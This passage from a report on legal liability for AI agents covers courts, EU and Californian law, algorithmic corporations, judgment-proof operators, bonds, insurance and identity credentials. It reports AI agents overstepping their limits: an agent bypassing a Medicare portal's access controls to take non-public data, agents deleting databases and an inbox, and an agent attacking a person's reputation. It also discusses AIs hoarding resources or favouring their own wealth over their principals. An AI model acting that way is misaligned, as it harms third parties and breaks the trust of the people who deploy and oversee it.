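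Yao compares an agent that abandons its user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for a departure from the job so great that the employer is no longer liable. The user would then owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design that allowed the agent to abandon the goal. Courts would use the agent's logs to decide whether a chain of steps connected the harmful act to the user's goal. If the company responsible for the logs had not kept them, the court could draw conclusions against it.

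Moving liability from the operator to the developer is fair to a user like Heyneman, who was the agent's victim as much as its operator, but it is riskier for strangers. Someone injured by a builder can sue the builder, but nobody can sue an AI agent, so the shift helps an injured stranger only if the developer can pay. Yao thinks the liability of MJ Rathbun's operator should depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. Shambaugh would be worse off if a court excused the operator for giving vague instructions, because he would then have to show which of several developers was at fault.

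Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, already makes a principal liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Under a similar rule for AI, leaving an AI agent unsupervised would count against Larkfield. Kolt notes that agency law limits liability to foreseeable harm, but doubts that this limit suits systems as unpredictable as AI agents.

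The party that could have prevented the harm will often be the developer. Suppose 1,000 companies run and monitor the same agent, and the developer could halve the remaining 1 per cent risk of harm by spending $200,000 on a redesign. The redesign would prevent about $1 million of damage a year. If only operators were liable, each would save at most $1,000 a year, and the developer would gain nothing unless its customers noticed the improvement and paid more for it.

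Courts should be more cautious with the second part of Kolt's test, who has the resources. If they always made the richest company involved pay, careless operators would have little to lose. Kolt also warns about holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care. A medical agent should be better at medicine than a general assistant, but a higher standard might lead large developers not to make one, leaving the market to smaller companies with less money for safety.

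### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes developers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products, including AI and other software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

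An operator that merely uses an agent is not liable under the Directive. It becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the agent and then supplies it or puts it into service. If a defect and an operator's carelessness both contributed to the harm, the developer still owes the victim the full amount. A credential therefore helps these victims most if it identifies the software and its version, as the "Software" entry did in the hotel example.

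Larkfield's supplier could not claim under the Directive, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files, but not for business data or purely financial losses. A European in Shambaugh's position could not claim for a damaged reputation either. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some of the most popular agent software.

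The EU had intended to make it easier to sue operators as well. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered negligence claims against developers and users of AI. Once a claimant had proved carelessness, a court could have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output, as long as the connection was reasonably likely. This might have helped the supplier in the example where monitoring would have prevented only two accidents in five. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against operators therefore still depend on each country's law, and victims usually have to prove the causal link themselves.

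Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue in their defence that the system acted autonomously. The statute treats developers and operators alike and does not divide responsibility between them. It also leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. Larkfield could not argue in its defence that its agent acted autonomously, but it could argue that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did, and AB 316 will change little if courts readily accept that argument.

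The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. Developers would therefore pay for unexpected harms that operators are badly placed to prevent. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the current gaps in liability especially serious for model developers.

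### When no human could have prevented the act

All these rules make a person or an ordinary company pay. Arbel and colleagues object that the person or company will often have had no practical way to prevent the harm. Suppose Larkfield chose a well-tested agent, gave it sensible instructions and paid for monitoring, and the agent still corrupted the supplier's system. The credential would identify Larkfield, but Larkfield could have done little more. Reviewing every step would have prevented the accident, but it would also have removed most of the reason for using an agent.

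Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It can make sense to hold Walmart liable, for instance if it ignored warnings about the employee. But a legal system that could punish only Walmart would have no leverage over the employee, who planned the murders and could most easily have decided against them. They think AI agents are in a similar position, because an agent's goals come from its training, its developer's instructions, its user's request and what it encounters while working, so no human fully knows or controls them.

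Some scholars conclude that the law needs "thick" identity as well as the "thin" identity that links an action to a human. Thick identity would sort AI systems into lasting units, each with a consistent set of goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that chose to do harm. They illustrate the difficulty with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. If instead the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna can accept every punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one.

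Agents are harder to tell apart than twins. Larkfield's agent might create twenty copies of itself for an afternoon, use a cheaper model from another company for part of the work, and run on an updated model the next day. The copies might all share one goal, or each might pursue only its own task. Researchers cannot yet reliably determine an AI's goals from its internal workings, and two agents with different goals can behave identically for a long time.

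### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid having to examine the goals at all. They propose a new type of company, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, which would work like this:

1. Human owners register the company, disclose that they own it and give it some money. A public registry lists its public keys.
2. An AI manager receives the master private key. With it, the manager can spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
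3. The manager gives other AIs limited digital permits. One might be allowed to read suppliers' price lists but not change anything, and another to spend up to $100.
4. Anyone dealing with these AIs checks their permits against the registry.
5. Whatever an AI does under the company's credentials counts in law as the company's own act. The company cannot disown a rogue sub-agent, and a victim can sue it for its assets.

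An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. The manager therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to watch the others closely. Companies whose managers choose badly will lose their assets and disappear. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, the surviving companies will behave like single agents with consistent goals, and that the law can influence them with fines and damages as it does ordinary companies.

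A fine on a company would deter its AI managers only if they try to protect the company's money. Kolt points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine would deter them. Programming them to value their own wealth could backfire, because they would then have a reason to put it ahead of the people they work for. Arbel and colleagues reply that a fine can deter an agent that neither enjoys money nor fears losing it, as long as the agent recognises that it needs resources to finish its work.

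That reply is reasonable for an agent that runs a warehouse for ten years, but weaker for one with a week to complete a task, since a court might take three years to order damages. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour when legal penalties change. This shows that models can respond to a penalty described to them, but not that an agent in the middle of a long task would stop to consider one. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes. Kolt thinks many harms will come from agents that are not competent enough for the job, and an agent that does not realise it is about to corrupt a database has no reason to hold back.

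The humans behind an A-corp would have weaker incentives too. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have put in. If Larkfield ran its agent through an A-corp with $20,000, monitoring would cost $3,000 and save Larkfield at most $800 a year. Courts can make owners pay more if they have given a company too little money for its risks, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to use this power aggressively. Owners could also withdraw the profits, which would leave the AI manager with less to protect. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful A-corps might let their AIs spend some of the money on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary.

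Critics might reasonably object to giving AI systems more money and power at all. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mainly for crime. An AI with harmful goals might also behave well until it had gathered enough resources to act on them. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what a registered company owns. That offers some protection against gradual misconduct, but seizure would come too late if the first serious offence were a catastrophe. Similarly, the process that weeds out badly run A-corps works only after people have been harmed.

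Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough operators to adopt the system voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle could not have checked its credentials first, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. So the law would eventually have to require agents to use A-corps and businesses to check them. Some of the benefits are possible without a new kind of company. Larkfield, for example, could already give its sub-agents narrow permits and keep signed records of who authorised what.

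### Liability and the number of agents

Arbel and colleagues also argue that making a human pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing. This is true of the harmful act itself, but operators also decide whether to run an agent at all. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A negligence rule mainly affects care, while strict liability affects both.

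Suppose Larkfield could run four agents in different regions, worth $9,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $2,500 a year to the company. Each needs $3,000 of monitoring and still causes suppliers an average of $2,000 of damage that nobody knows how to prevent. Under a negligence rule, Larkfield pays for the monitoring but not for the remaining damage, because it has taken reasonable care, so it runs the three agents worth more than $3,000. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay up to $2,000 in damages for each agent, so it would run only two. Dropping the third is the right decision because that agent brings in $4,000 but costs Larkfield and its suppliers $5,000 in total.

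Larkfield has other options that do not require predicting what the agent will do. It could give the agent read-only access, choose a model with a better safety record, or wait a year for a more reliable one. If many operators did the same, developers would have a commercial reason to make safer agents, even if the law made only operators liable.

The objection about thin identity is therefore much stronger against negligence than against strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a credential may identify an operator who took reasonable care and owes nothing, which leaves the victim unpaid and too many agents running. Under strict liability, that operator has to pay, and could have run fewer agents. But strict liability also discourages some useful agents, such as the volunteer's bug-fixer, and it cannot influence an agent at the moment the agent acts, which is what Arbel and colleagues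 want thick identity for.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task entered a restricted part of an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It bypassed the portal's access controls and obtained non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The agent could be traced to OpenAI, which was both its developer and its operator, so responsibility did not have to be divided. OpenAI could also easily have afforded a large penalty.

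EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, twelve weeks later, on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached any individual's records. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

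The consequences were mostly political. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and criticised how long OpenAI had taken to disclose it. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed that there were delays within the government too. By November the government was planning tighter rules for AI. No fine, prosecution or award of damages appears to have followed by early December.

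The liability rules help explain why. Damages compensate for losses, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. Even under strict liability, OpenAI might have owed little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. Criminal law does not require a financial loss, but the basic Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to someone who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Prosecutors would struggle to show this if OpenAI's staff had only asked an agent to do health research. If a human researcher had knowingly bypassed the same controls, prosecutors would have had an obvious person to charge.

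A duty to report such breaches promptly, with fines for delay, would fit this case better than a claim for damages. OpenAI's staff could control how quickly they reported a breach, whatever the agent did, and the fine would not depend on how much damage the government could prove. Without such a duty, the main pressure on OpenAI came from bad publicity and the prospect of stricter laws. A small company whose agent did the same thing would probably face less of this pressure and would probably not have to explain itself to a prime minister.

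## Operators who cannot pay

OpenAI could have paid almost any damages that an Australian court might have ordered over the Medicare breach, but many operators could not. In the earlier examples, Larkfield had ample assets, so it stood to lose the full $200,000 if a court held it liable. If it has only $50,000, it can't lose more than that. Monitoring then saves it an average of only $1,197 a year, even if a credential makes the chance of tracing the company as high as 0.95. That is less than the $3,000 monitoring costs, so Larkfield does not buy it.

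Economists call an operator *judgment-proof* if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person has no more reason to take care than if the damage could only be $30,000, because they can lose at most $30,000 in either case.

Better tracing cannot solve this problem. Even if every accident ended in a judgment against Larkfield, monitoring would save it only $2,000 a year, less than monitoring costs. With an enforcement probability of about 0.6, the company would need about $125,000 at stake before monitoring was worth buying. Multiplying the damages would not help, because Larkfield could not pay even the original sum. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment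 proof injurer" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing them. A credential addresses only the first problem, because it makes it harder for a defendant to disappear without adding to the defendant's assets.

Judgment-proof operators may also run agents that do more harm than good. Without monitoring, Larkfield's agent causes an average of $10,000 of damage a year, but because the company can lose at most $50,000, it expects to pay only about $1,500 of that. It would therefore run an agent that earned it $2,000 a year.

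The problem is somewhat milder under a negligence rule, as Shavell shows, because an operator that takes reasonable care escapes liability. If monitoring guaranteed that Larkfield would win in court, it would be worth paying for once Larkfield had about $100,000 at stake, instead of $125,000. Trout mentions another small incentive to take care. A victim cannot claim money already spent on precautions, so they cost a poor company slightly less than their price. At a 1 per cent risk of an accident, that discount on $3,000 of monitoring is about $18.

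### Cheap agents and thinly funded companies

How much damage an agent can do depends little on its operator's wealth. OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, runs on an ordinary computer and can read email, deploy code and execute system commands, according to *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* by the actuary James Li. One OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents destroyed business databases with a single action. A student or a three-person start-up can run such an agent, which could do far more damage than they could pay for.

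A richer operator can make itself judgment-proof on purpose. Suppose Larkfield has $1 million and runs four agents. It sets up a separate company with $10,000 for each agent, and gets each agent a valid credential naming the company that runs it. Monitoring would now save each company only $239 a year in expected damages, so none of them buys it.

When Larkfield ran its agents itself, monitoring and damages cost it an average of $4,197 a year for each agent. Each small company expects to pay only $299. The arrangement saves Larkfield almost $3,900 per agent, minus the cost of keeping the companies registered, but raises its suppliers' average losses from $2,000 to $10,000 per agent. A supplier could trace an accident to "Larkfield Agent 3 Ltd" within minutes, but the company would have only $10,000 to pay damages.

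Some evidence suggests that firms respond to liability in this way. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards such as occupational diseases, which may appear decades after a worker's exposure, giving a firm time to move dangerous work into a separate company before anyone sues. Using a regression analysis of small firms that entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors. They concluded that firms separating hazardous work from their assets may be a significant problem. However, higher liability can also draw in small firms through ordinary competition, so their entry does not prove that anyone was avoiding damages.

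Oil and gas wells provide more direct evidence. An owner has to seal a well at the end of its life, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, but can first sell it to a company that may go bankrupt. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in four US states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent changed operators in a typical year, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Low-value wells changed hands more often and tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than those that had stayed with their owners.

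Some of these sales may have been good for everyone, because a small company with lower costs can keep an old well running profitably. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. But lower costs do not explain why buyers left so many idle wells unsealed. The owner of an ageing and unreliable agent could sell it to a company with little money for the same reason that an oil company sells an ageing well.

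Most accidents caused by agents come to light quickly, unlike occupational diseases, so operators have less time to move money. Discovery could take longer if an agent wrote insecure software that nobody attacked for years.

### When courts look behind a company

Larkfield's scheme depends on limited liability, which lets people invest in a business without risking their homes or having to supervise every decision. Courts sometimes set it aside, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. They are most likely to do so when owners treated the company's money as their own or used the company to commit fraud. Putting too little money into the company counts against the owners in many American courts but is often not enough by itself. English courts pierce the veil less readily, generally only if someone used the company to evade an existing legal obligation.

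It can be hard to make a company's owners pay. In the New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was run over by a taxi belonging to one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company owned just two taxis and carried the legal minimum of insurance, $10,000 per taxi. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make Carlton personally liable, and that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. A court that followed this reasoning would not make Larkfield pay just because it had set up one company per agent.

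Company law usually doesn't require founders to put in much money at the start. Shavell noted in 1986 that Delaware let founders choose the amount and that Kentucky had abolished its $1,000 minimum.

Limited liability does not protect people from claims over their own carelessness. If a company's owner personally gave an agent a supplier's administrator password and told it to do whatever was necessary, the supplier could sue the owner as well as the company. But the supplier would need to know who gave the instructions, and a credential that names only the company would not show this. Issuers should therefore also record the company's owners and the employee responsible for each agent.

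### Criminal penalties

Someone with no money can still go to prison, so Shavell includes criminal penalties among the possible remedies. These penalties can encourage monitoring even if a conviction is unlikely. An individual in Larkfield's position, with $50,000 at stake, would need another $1,803 a year of expected savings to make monitoring worthwhile. If one accident in twenty led to a conviction, monitoring would cut the chance of a conviction by 0.2 percentage points a year. That would be enough for anyone who dreaded a conviction as much as losing about $900,000, as many people probably do.

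But most serious offences require intention, knowledge or recklessness, and an operator who merely skipped some monitoring would rarely meet that standard. Criminal law is better suited to someone who uses an agent to steal, or who keeps running it after it has damaged several systems. Prosecutors must also meet a higher standard of proof than a supplier suing for damages, and they need a human defendant, since no court can imprison a company. Shavell adds that criminal punishment is expensive for society. Prosecuting every careless hobbyist would be excessive and impractical.

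### Minimum assets and bonds

A government could allow people to run certain agents only if they had enough money to pay for an accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that such a rule can help because it excludes the people who would otherwise take the least care. It does not make anyone else more careful. If the minimum for Larkfield's type of agent were slightly above $125,000, every company that met it would find monitoring worth buying.

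The minimum should normally be lower than the harm. A company with $190,000 has nearly the same reason to take care as one with $200,000, so excluding it would remove a useful agent and add very little safety. High minimums can exclude many such companies. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that its average yearly losses are about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude firms that could easily afford to cover those average losses.

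In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh consider people who can limit the size of an accident but not its likelihood. They find that banning people who are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm they might cause, can be the best policy. A company with $50,000 gains nothing by reducing a possible loss from $200,000 to $100,000, because either loss would bankrupt it. A spending cap on an AI agent also limits the size of a loss but not its likelihood, so poor operators may have little financial reason to set one.

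A minimum-asset requirement helps only if the money is still there when a victim sues. Larkfield could show an inspector $130,000 and pay it out to its owners the next day. A *bond* prevents this because the operator deposits money with the authorities, who keep it until the risk has passed. The disadvantage is the cost. If Larkfield had to pay 10 per cent a year to raise capital, a $130,000 deposit would cost it $13,000 a year, more than the average damage its agent would do without monitoring.

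Most small operators would instead buy a *surety bond*, in which an insurer promises to pay up to a set amount if the operator does not. The insurer charges a fee and can try to recover any payment from the operator. But Larkfield would still have only $50,000 of its own to lose, so the bond would make it more careful only if the insurer charged careless customers more or turned them away.

Governments also have to keep bonds large enough. For decades, a company could cover all its oil and gas wells on US federal land with a single bond of $150,000, an amount set in 1951. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a budget watchdog, cites a 2019 government audit that found an average bond of $2,122 per well, compared with an average cleanup cost of $71,000. The government did not raise the minimums until 2024. Agents' capabilities grow much faster than the cost of cleaning up oil wells, so a fixed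 bond could be too small within a year.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

Texas provides the best evidence that making judgment-proof companies pay in advance can reduce harm. A law passed in June 2001 required every oil and gas producer to post a bond at its next yearly licence renewal, starting in March 2002. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare producers before and after the change. Because the state had assigned each producer's renewal month, some had to post bonds almost a year before others, so Boomhower could also compare the output of producers with and without bonds in the same month.

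Many of the smallest producers left the industry, while large ones were barely affected. The figures in the table come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”*.

| Producers | Left the industry in the year before bonding | Left in the year bonding began |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% |

Environmental damage fell sharply after the rule. Producers leaving the industry went from abandoning about 16 unsealed wells a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24 per cent. Well blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

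Texas might have improved anyway, so Boomhower also used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. This gave an estimated fall in blowouts of 51 per cent, though the estimate is less precise. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so the blowout figures do not show whether the companies with new bonds were the ones that improved. The evidence on abandoned wells is stronger because it can be linked to particular companies. The improvement there was concentrated among small companies.

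The bonds worked partly by changing which companies were in the industry. Insurers based their prices on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The small drillers with the worst records left, and production moved to larger companies with better records. Output among the smallest 80 per cent of producers fell by about 5 per cent when the rule began to apply to them.

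In 2003, supporters of a bill to ease the bonding requirement argued that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. Similar complaints would be likely if operators of AI agents had to post bonds.

Bonds may also be harder to enforce for agents than for wells. A well stays in one place and needs a licence, whereas someone can copy an agent in seconds. Credentials could help, because an issuer could refuse them to any operator without a bond, or record the amount of the bond in the credential so that a booking service could see whether the operator had money set aside for claims.

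### Why insurance works only if the insurer can observe care

A company with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A government that wants such people and companies to be insured generally has to require it, as most governments do for drivers.

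Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive to take care because a careless operator pays a higher premium every year, even if it never has an accident. Suppose Larkfield, which has $50,000, must insure for the full $200,000, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims.

| Situation | Yearly cost without monitoring | Yearly cost with monitoring | Does Larkfield buy monitoring? |
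|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1,496 | $3,299 | No |
| Insurer can check for monitoring | $5,985 | $4,197 | Yes |
| Insurer cannot check | $5,985 | $8,985 | No |

If the insurer can check whether Larkfield has monitoring, buying it reduces the premium by $4,788, which is more than the $3,000 that monitoring costs. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same premium either way, and monitoring saves Larkfield nothing because the insurer pays for any accident.

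Insurance can make an operator less careful than it would be without cover if the premium doesn't depend on how much care it takes. Without insurance, Larkfield would have bought monitoring for $1,000, because monitoring would have reduced its expected damages by $1,197. With full cover and a fixed premium, it would not buy monitoring at any price. Shavell's 2005 paper shows that even partial cover can have this effect. Someone with $200,000 who faces a possible $1 million loss and pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose, and so takes less care.

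An insurer can easily check whether an operator has bought a monitoring service or set a spending cap. It is harder to check whether employees write sensible instructions or respond to warnings, especially since they can change an agent's instructions every day. Insurers can reduce the problem by reviewing the agent's logs or by refusing claims from operators that broke agreed safety rules. They can also make operators pay the first part of each claim, provided an operator as small as Larkfield can afford it.

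Operators still need to be traceable when they are insured. If a supplier had only a 0.2 chance of tracing Larkfield, the insurer would expect few claims, and monitoring would reduce the premium by only $1,008. Larkfield would not buy the monitoring even if the insurer could observe everything. Combining a credential with compulsory insurance can therefore work in cases where either one alone would fail.

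Compulsory insurance also excludes some operators who ought to take part. Shavell points out that people may value an activity at more than its expected harm but lack the cash for the premium, especially if the benefit to them is not financial. A business can often borrow against its future profits, but the volunteer who runs a bug-fixing agent has no profits to borrow against. A donor or a software foundation could pay the premium instead.

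Insurance also does not deter deliberate harm. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, notes that people cannot insure themselves against the consequences of their own intentional attacks.

### Making better-funded parties liable

A court or legislature could instead make a richer party, such as a parent company, a lender or the agent's developer, pay for the operator's accidents. Shavell argues that this reduces risk if the richer party has its own assets at stake and can control what the operator does. A parent company that had to pay for all the damage its subsidiaries caused would gain nothing by splitting its agents among them, and could order the subsidiaries to install monitoring.

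A lender might know very little about how a borrower uses its agents. If the lender had to pay for accidents the agents caused, it could only charge all such borrowers more interest. This would discourage some risky projects, but it would not reward careful borrowers, and the higher interest would leave borrowers with less to lose. Lenders might also move their own money where victims could not claim it.

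After the US offshore oil producers Fieldwood and Cox went bankrupt, previous owners of their wells had to contribute to the cleanup, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle*, which calls this "boomerang liability". A company that expects to remain responsible after a sale has a reason to choose a buyer that can pay. An equivalent rule for AI agents would keep Larkfield liable for an agent it had sold or moved into a subsidiary with no assets.

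Model vendors and hosting companies could also be held liable, since many have money and can refuse service to a careless operator. Holding them liable would be most useful where they can see what an agent is doing. Making them pay for every customer's mistakes could lead them to turn away small operators, including careful ones.

If nobody connected with the agent can pay, potential victims can insure themselves, or the government can set up a compensation fund. Shavell compares this kind of insurance to the policies that drivers buy against accidents with uninsured motorists. A supplier with this cover could repair its ordering system, but Larkfield would have no additional reason to prevent the damage.

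### Insurance for AI agents in 2026

Insurers are only beginning to cover agents, and many are trying to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. A small business might therefore learn only after an accident that its ordinary liability insurance does not cover its agent.

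Policies without an exclusion can leave gaps too. Xu and colleagues explain that cyber and software insurance mainly covers security breaches, service outages and professional errors. An agent that deletes a stranger's database while trying to follow its instructions does not clearly fall under any of these. Model vendors often disclaim responsibility for such losses in their contracts.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling specialist policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI product performs worse than expected. The policies suit a company with a tested chatbot better than a hobbyist with an experimental agent, because an insurer needs some measure of how the product should perform.

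The main difficulty with insurance is pricing. Insurers estimate a new driver's risk from millions of earlier accidents, but agents have no comparable claims history. Li adds that agents behave unpredictably and often leave sparse records, so it can be hard to establish afterwards what went wrong.

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should not set one price for each AI product, because the same model might be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. They price each customer's use of an agent for a particular task, based on a log of the agent's actions and the value of what it could damage. In a simulated portfolio, their method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. A flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000.

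The simulation is weak evidence of how accurately the method would predict real claims, because Xu and colleagues had to construct the losses with their own rules. They also tested the method on logs of 1,000 real coding tasks, using it to decide when to stop an agent or ask a human to review its next step. They estimate that this reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent. An insurer that could intervene in this way would know much more about how careful its customers are than a car insurer does, but customers would have to let it see their agents' activity.

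The method works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, such as answering billing questions. Xu and colleagues do not think an unrestricted general-purpose agent is insurable by itself, because its past actions reveal too little about what it might do next. The kind of agent that attacked Shambaugh would therefore be hard to insure.

Insurers also worry that many agents could fail at once. If 1,000 companies like Larkfield bought $200,000 of cover and installed monitoring, their insurer would expect to pay about $1.2 million in claims in a normal year. But if the companies all used the same model and a faulty update made every agent corrupt a supplier's system, claims could reach $200 million in a day. Adding more customers would not spread this risk, because the update would affect them too. The insurer would have to limit its payments, buy insurance of its own, or rely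 on the government to cover the largest losses.

A law requiring every operator to have insurance in 2026 would exclude many who could not find a reasonably priced policy. A government could start by requiring it for agents that make payments or change other companies' records. These tasks are narrow enough for insurers to compare operators, and the possible losses are large enough to justify the cost of checking.

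## Operators who are anonymous or use someone else's identity

An operator with no money for a court to take can still lose its credential. If the most useful services accept only agents with credentials, revocation shuts the operator out without a lawsuit, even if nobody knows the operator's name. But revocation is a weak penalty if the operator can buy a new credential for a few dollars.

### The price of starting again

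Let *g* be the extra money an operator makes by abusing a service before the issuer cancels its credential. Let *k* be the price of a replacement, and *V* the value of the standing that the operator loses, such as good reviews or a higher spending limit. Abuse pays if:

g > k + V

For example, an agent that writes fake reviews for paying customers might earn its operator $10 an hour more than honest work would. If the issuer takes three hours to notice and cancel the credential, *g* is $30. The table compares this operator with some others. The figures are invented.

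| Operator | g | k | V | Result of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, cheap credential | $30 | $3 | $0 | Gains $27 |
| Newcomer, expensive credential | $30 | $40 | $0 | Loses $10 |
| Established operator, cheap credential | $30 | $3 | $400 | Loses $373 |
| Established operator, one large fraud | $5,000 | $3 | $400 | Gains $4,597 |

The newcomer with a cheap credential can make another $27 with each replacement, indefinitely. The issuer could stop this without raising its price by cancelling credentials within 18 minutes, because the agent would then earn less than the $3 a replacement costs. But an issuer that rushes makes more mistakes, and these mainly hurt honest operators, since a wrongful cancellation costs the established operator $403 and the newcomer $3.

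The risk of losing good standing deters an operator from small abuses, but not from a single large one, and it doesn't deter operators who are about to leave the business. An operator can also build up good standing to use in a later fraud. The certificate holder who signed more than 60 harmless files before signing malware had a clean record until then.

### One operator with many identities

The newcomer could use 200 credentials at once and make $5,400 in three hours. Its agents could also recommend one another, and a customer who read the recommendations would think that 200 strangers agreed.

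In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) gave that name to one participant posing as many. The paper is about networks in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Keeping a file on five computers protects it if one of them is dishonest, but not if all five are really one computer.

Douceur proved that a large network of strangers cannot prevent one party from posing as many members without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. If the network sets each newcomer a puzzle that takes a computer a minute to solve, the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with a hundred times that member's computing power can pass as a hundred members. The network would also have to test everyone at the same moment, or one computer could join under a new name every minute. Vouching does not solve the problem either, because if the network admits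 anyone whom five members vouch for, an attacker who gets five false members in can use them to admit any number of others.

Agents therefore need an issuer that checks who is applying, but Douceur did not explain how it should prevent anyone from getting two identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, someone generally has to do this by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow. The issuer also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

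Checking each applicant's real identity is not enough if one person can hold unlimited credentials. China's registry, for example, lets one person register any number of agents. A court can trace every agent to its owner, but a customer reading 200 recommendations cannot tell whether one person's agents wrote them all.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Identities that are easy to replace also harm honest newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members meet in random pairs. If both members of a pair cooperate, each gains 1 point. If both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the past behaviour of any name. In each round, some members leave and new ones replace them.

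Members can keep cooperation going by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round, provided nobody can change names. If members can easily change names, a cheat can come back under a new one. The members could threaten to stop cooperating if anyone ever cheats, but then one malicious member, or one honest mistake, would end cooperation for everyone.

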